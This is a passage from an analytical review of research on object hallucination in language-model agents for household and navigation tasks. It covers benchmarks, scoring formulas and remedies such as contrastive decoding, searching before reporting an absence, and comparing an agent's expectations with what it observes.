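| Qwen-14B | 3.6 | 26.4 | 36.6 | 13.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

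In VirtualHome, contradiction produced the highest hallucination rate for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which hallucinated more with synonyms.

### What a rise of 40 times means

Chakraborty and colleagues report that their alterations raise hallucination rates by up to 40 times. The percentages are more informative than this ratio, which depends heavily on the base rate and is undefined when the base rate is zero. GPT-4o's rate rose 37-fold, from 1.0% to 36.8%, while the distilled Llama model's rate less than tripled but ended higher, at 57.1%. In BEHAVIOR, where the instructions state the goals more directly and base rates are lower, Qwen-14B's rate rose more than 150-fold, from 0.41% to 63.1%. The higher rates come from prompts written to provoke the error, not from ordinary household requests.

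A high CHAIR rate can also come from a very short plan. In BEHAVIOR's contradictory scenes, Gemma-2-9B's goals left out most of the impossible task, mentioning only 19.7% of the missing objects, but 73.1% of the objects they did mention were missing from the scene.

Some plans avoid absent objects and are still bad. Told to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom without one, a model set the goal of turning on the shower. When the scene contradicts the task, the right response is to refuse or return an empty plan. Among VirtualHome responses that named no absent objects, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused or returned an empty plan 74% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 66% and Mistral Large 17%. When only one needed object was missing, the five models checked did so in 3 to 20% of the responses that named no absent objects.

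Feedback helped more when it was specific. In contradictory scenes, Llama-3-8B had a POPE rate of 66%. Telling the model only that its answer did not fit the scene lowered the rate to 59%, while naming the absent objects lowered it to 25%. Software has to compare the goals with the object list to write that second message, and the same comparison could be used to block the plan instead, though it would not catch the shower case.

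### Contrasting the scene with a distorted copy

In *3D-VCD*, Ogunleye, Abdelrahman and Lourentzou (2026) tried to reduce such errors without training by applying the formula of visual contrastive decoding to the object list. The model runs once with the true list and once with a copy in which some objects have the wrong category and all have slightly wrong positions and sizes. With both runs batched, an answer takes about 2.5 seconds instead of 2.

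One test was 3D-POPE, which applies POPE's yes-or-no questions to three-dimensional rooms. The controller again receives text, a list of each object's category, position and size. The last column of the table is calculated from the published recall and share of "yes" answers.

| Questions | Accuracy, 3D-LLM → 3D-VCD | "Yes" answers | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.1% → 68.0% | 99.8% → 75.2% | about 100% → 57% |
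| Popular | 49.9% → 54.0% | 99.9% → 89.0% | about 100% → 85% |
| Adversarial | 49.9% → 54.9% | 99.9% → 87.8% | about 100% → 83% |

The baseline, 3D-LLM, answered "yes" to almost everything. 3D-VCD clearly helped on random questions, but on the harder ones the model still said that more than four in five absent objects were present. Its adversarial F1 of 67.3% is barely above the 66.7% that always answering "yes" would score. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Ogunleye and colleagues give the baseline's F1 on random questions as 66.7% in their main results and 63% in a later comparison of distortions.

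These errors are striking because the answer is in the text. In an example from the supplement to *3D-VCD*, the list included a fan but no lamp. When the model was asked about lamps, it replied that there was one and cited the fan's entry.

On HEAL, some of the results look much better. For Qwen-14B in contradictory scenes, the method reduced the share of absent objects from 53.9% to 1.5%. With distractors, that share fell only from 4.1% to 3.6%, while the share of invalid object states fell from 16.5% to 5.0%. When a needed object was removed, the share of absent objects rose from 3.5% to 4.7%. For Llama-3-8B with distractors, the method increased the share of invalid states from 9.5% to 12.4%.

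The HEAL results, however, are weak evidence of how the method would work on a robot in a home. Ogunleye and colleagues contrasted each altered prompt with the clean prompt it came from, instead of distorting the scene. They treated the altered prompt as the distorted copy, so the formula favours whatever the clean prompt supports. A robot that receives a misleading instruction has no clean version to compare it with. The 3D-POPE results do not have this problem, since any program can distort a list.

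### Searching before reporting an absence

HEAL's models could tell that an object was absent by reading a complete list, but a robot in an unfamiliar building has to search. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in scans of real buildings, where an agent moves from one viewpoint to the next. At each viewpoint, the agent can move on, stop and identify the target object, or report "not found".

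One instruction in each pair asks for an object that is in the named room. To write the other, a language model replaced the object with a plausible alternative, and an object detector searched every view of the room to confirm that the alternative was absent. People checked 5% of the pairs and found errors in fewer than 2% of those. Requests for absent objects are realistic, since Su and colleagues cite research in which people misremembered where an object was about once in seven attempts.

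Half of the instructions are impossible, so an agent that always reported "not found" would make the right decision half the time without looking. One view of a room rarely settles whether it contains a plate, and a correct report made at the door is a guess. The main score, REV-SPL, therefore gives each episode

R · D · C · [ℓ / max(p, ℓ)] · min(1, p / ℓ)

and averages the results. R is 1 if the agent reached the right room, and D is 1 if its final decision was correct. Otherwise they are 0. C is the share of the room's objects that came into view, p is the length of the agent's search inside the room, and ℓ is the length of a reference search. If the instruction mentions a landmark, such as a chair beside the target, the reference search covers the viewpoints from which the original object was visible. Without a landmark, it moves through the room to bring as many objects as possible into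 view.

Suppose the object is absent and the reference search has a length of 10. An agent that searches for 10 and sees 90% of the room's objects scores 0.9. An agent that gives up after 2, having seen 40%, scores 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and one that reports "not found" on entering scores 0. Searching too long also lowers the score: an agent that sees every object but takes 20 scores 0.5.

As written, the formula applies the same discount when the object is present. An agent that spots the plate from the doorway and correctly stops there would also score 0, even though it had no need to search further.

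| Agent | What chooses the next move | Reached the room | Reached it and decided correctly | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavGPT | Language model reading image captions | 8.2% | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| SoM-Gemini | VLM seeing images with numbered markers | 39.4% | 22.0% | 1.5% |
| MapGPT | GPT model with a text map | 30.0% | 14.0% | 3.2% |
| DUET | Network trained on example routes | 53.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% |
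| ROAM, with GPT-4o | DUET to the room, then a language model | 62.6% | 41.4% | 5.6% |
| ROAM, with GPT-3.5 | DUET to the room, then a language model | 58.6% | 37.6% | 6.1% |

All the agents work from panoramic images, directly or through captions. Su and colleagues, who designed ROAM, used no RL. The low scores have several causes. Many agents never reached the room, and those that did decided correctly only 47 to 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Even in ROAM's correct episodes, the average score was only about 0.14 to 0.16, mainly because its searches were much shorter or longer than the reference.

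The opposite error, reporting that a present object is missing, often came from failed navigation. For ROAM with GPT-3.5, 56% of these false reports came from failing to reach the room, 31% from failing to recognise the object, and 13% from poor control of the search. ROAM reports success as soon as its object detector is confident enough. Since the dataset's builders also used a detector to discard replacements that seemed to be present, ROAM may have faced fewer false detections than it would in an ordinary home.

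### Newer models in unfamiliar buildings

The language models in VLN-NF are now old. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven VLMs, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in 16 simulated buildings. The task was to explore a building, map its contents and choose the safest room for an evacuation. The models saw one image at a time and had no RL training on the task.

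When the models recorded their map in an external notepad, 90% of Gemini 4 Argon's entries matched objects it had seen and placed them in the right room. The figures were 70% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 68% for GPT-6 Sol, and 15 to 69% for the eight open models. The false entries include duplicates and real objects placed in the wrong room, so not all of them were invented. La Malfa and colleagues turned reasoning off for the Claude and GPT models and set it low for Gemini, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

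With the notepad, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each stopped before visiting every room in 74% of episodes, compared with 21% and 10%, respectively, without it. An agent's report that an object was missing from the building would be weak evidence if the agent had left rooms unvisited.

The models sometimes chose a room based on its name rather than its contents. The researchers swapped the chosen room's name with another room's, left the recorded objects where they were, and asked for the final choice again. The three commercial models followed the name in 22% of runs, compared with 5% when the prompt stayed the same. Gemini 4 Argon was the only model that showed no such effect.

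### Memories of a scene that has changed

An agent can also pursue something that is no longer there. *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, August 2026) tested this with FrozenLake, a game on an 8-by-8 grid in which the agent must cross the ice without stepping into a hole. The agent's memory is a text note for each cell, such as a note that the ice at (2,5) is safe. The researchers changed some ice into holes and some holes into ice. They then showed the agent the whole current grid, either as text or as an image, and asked which notes were out of date. They tested six models without training them.

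With text grids, four models had an average F1 above 0.88 at finding outdated notes. With images of the same grids, Qwen3.6-Plus still scored 0.887, but GLM-5.1 fell by 0.830 to 0.067, GPT-4o by 0.598, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.134. Qwen's score barely fell, so the images were readable.

GLM-5.1 called a "safe" note outdated 4.5% of the time when the cell was now a hole and 5.0% of the time when it was still safe, so the picture made almost no difference to its answers. Its explanations still described the picture. It once said with full confidence that a cell was light blue ice when the image showed a dark hole. This resembles a mirage, except that the model had been given an image.

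Sun and Zhang conclude that the model followed its memory and had no problem with recognition. The flat rate does not establish this, because a model that could not read the grid might also fall back on the notes. Asking the model for the colour of each cell without the notes would separate the two explanations.

Four of the models also played the game, with the current grid given as text. The table shows how often the agent stepped into a hole after a cluster of changes, over 250 episodes for each entry. In the filtered version, the model first removed the notes it judged outdated.

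| Model | All old notes | Filtered notes | No notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 31.6% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% |

False notes clearly hurt the agent's performance, even though it could see the correct grid at every step. The experiment can't show how useful memory is, because an agent that sees the whole grid doesn't need it. Filtering the notes gave no consistent benefit in a smaller test with images, where several models could not tell which notes to remove.

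False notes do not explain all the deaths. GPT-4o's success rate was not measurably higher when exactly the false notes were removed than when it filtered the notes itself. With no notes, it still walked into a hole in 28.0% of episodes, although the text in its prompt gave the position of every hole.

### Misreading, compliance and belief inertia

Perception accounts for a large share of the failures in FrozenLake's image version, but a much smaller share in HEAL. Chakraborty and colleagues gave three VLMs the distractor prompts with the scene shown as an image, described in text, or both. The POPE rate was 32 to 47% with images, 30 to 41% with text and 24 to 36% with both. Most of the errors remained with text alone, which doesn't require the models to recognise objects visually.

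The models' acceptance of the instruction better explains many of the errors in HEAL. Two of the smaller reasoning models wrote that the washing machine was not on the list, then concluded that the task implied one and included it in the goals. Written reasoning does not always accurately show how a model reached its answer, but a model that had simply failed to read the list would not have written that the machine was missing.

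Other agents do not adjust when the environment contradicts their expectations. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, call this belief inertia. Their agents received only text. Some had been trained with RL on the tasks, while others had learned by imitation. In one example, the agent's latest observation lists a knife on the table, but the agent reasons that it still needs to find a knife and searches for one.

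To measure a belief, the researchers added a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as whether the key is in the box, and compared the scores of the two answers:

belief = y · [(yes − no, with the history) − (yes − no, without it)]

The term y is 1 if the correct answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no", so a positive result means the agent favors the correct answer. Subtracting the scores computed without the history removes any general preference for one answer.

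They applied this to 100 cases in which an agent had ignored an observation. The belief was close to zero before the relevant action. It became strongly negative after the action but before the result arrived, as if the agent had already assumed an outcome. The observation then raised it only slightly, and it stayed negative in both the RL-trained and the imitation-trained agents. So RL on the task did not remove the problem. These results cannot show how common the problem is, because the sample includes only cases in which the agent ignored an observation.

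Adding a correct description of the environment to the history made the belief positive and raised the success rate. This supports the idea that the false belief caused the failures, although the description may also have contained useful facts beyond the one the agent had ignored.

In Wang and colleagues' remedy, the agent writes down what it expects from its last action, compares this with the observation, and then updates a short summary of the environment. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, this raised success on unfamiliar household tasks in the text game ALFWorld from 70.8% to 79.1%. The benefit does not seem to come from more thinking alone. With DeepSeek V3.2, prompted but not trained, the method succeeded on 49.8% of tasks, while repeated reflection succeeded on 46.3% and used more tokens.

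The comparison step needs an accurate observation, which a text game supplies. An agent that works from images would have to compare its expectations with its own reading of the scene. If it misread images as GLM-5.1 did in FrozenLake, the comparison would confirm the false belief.
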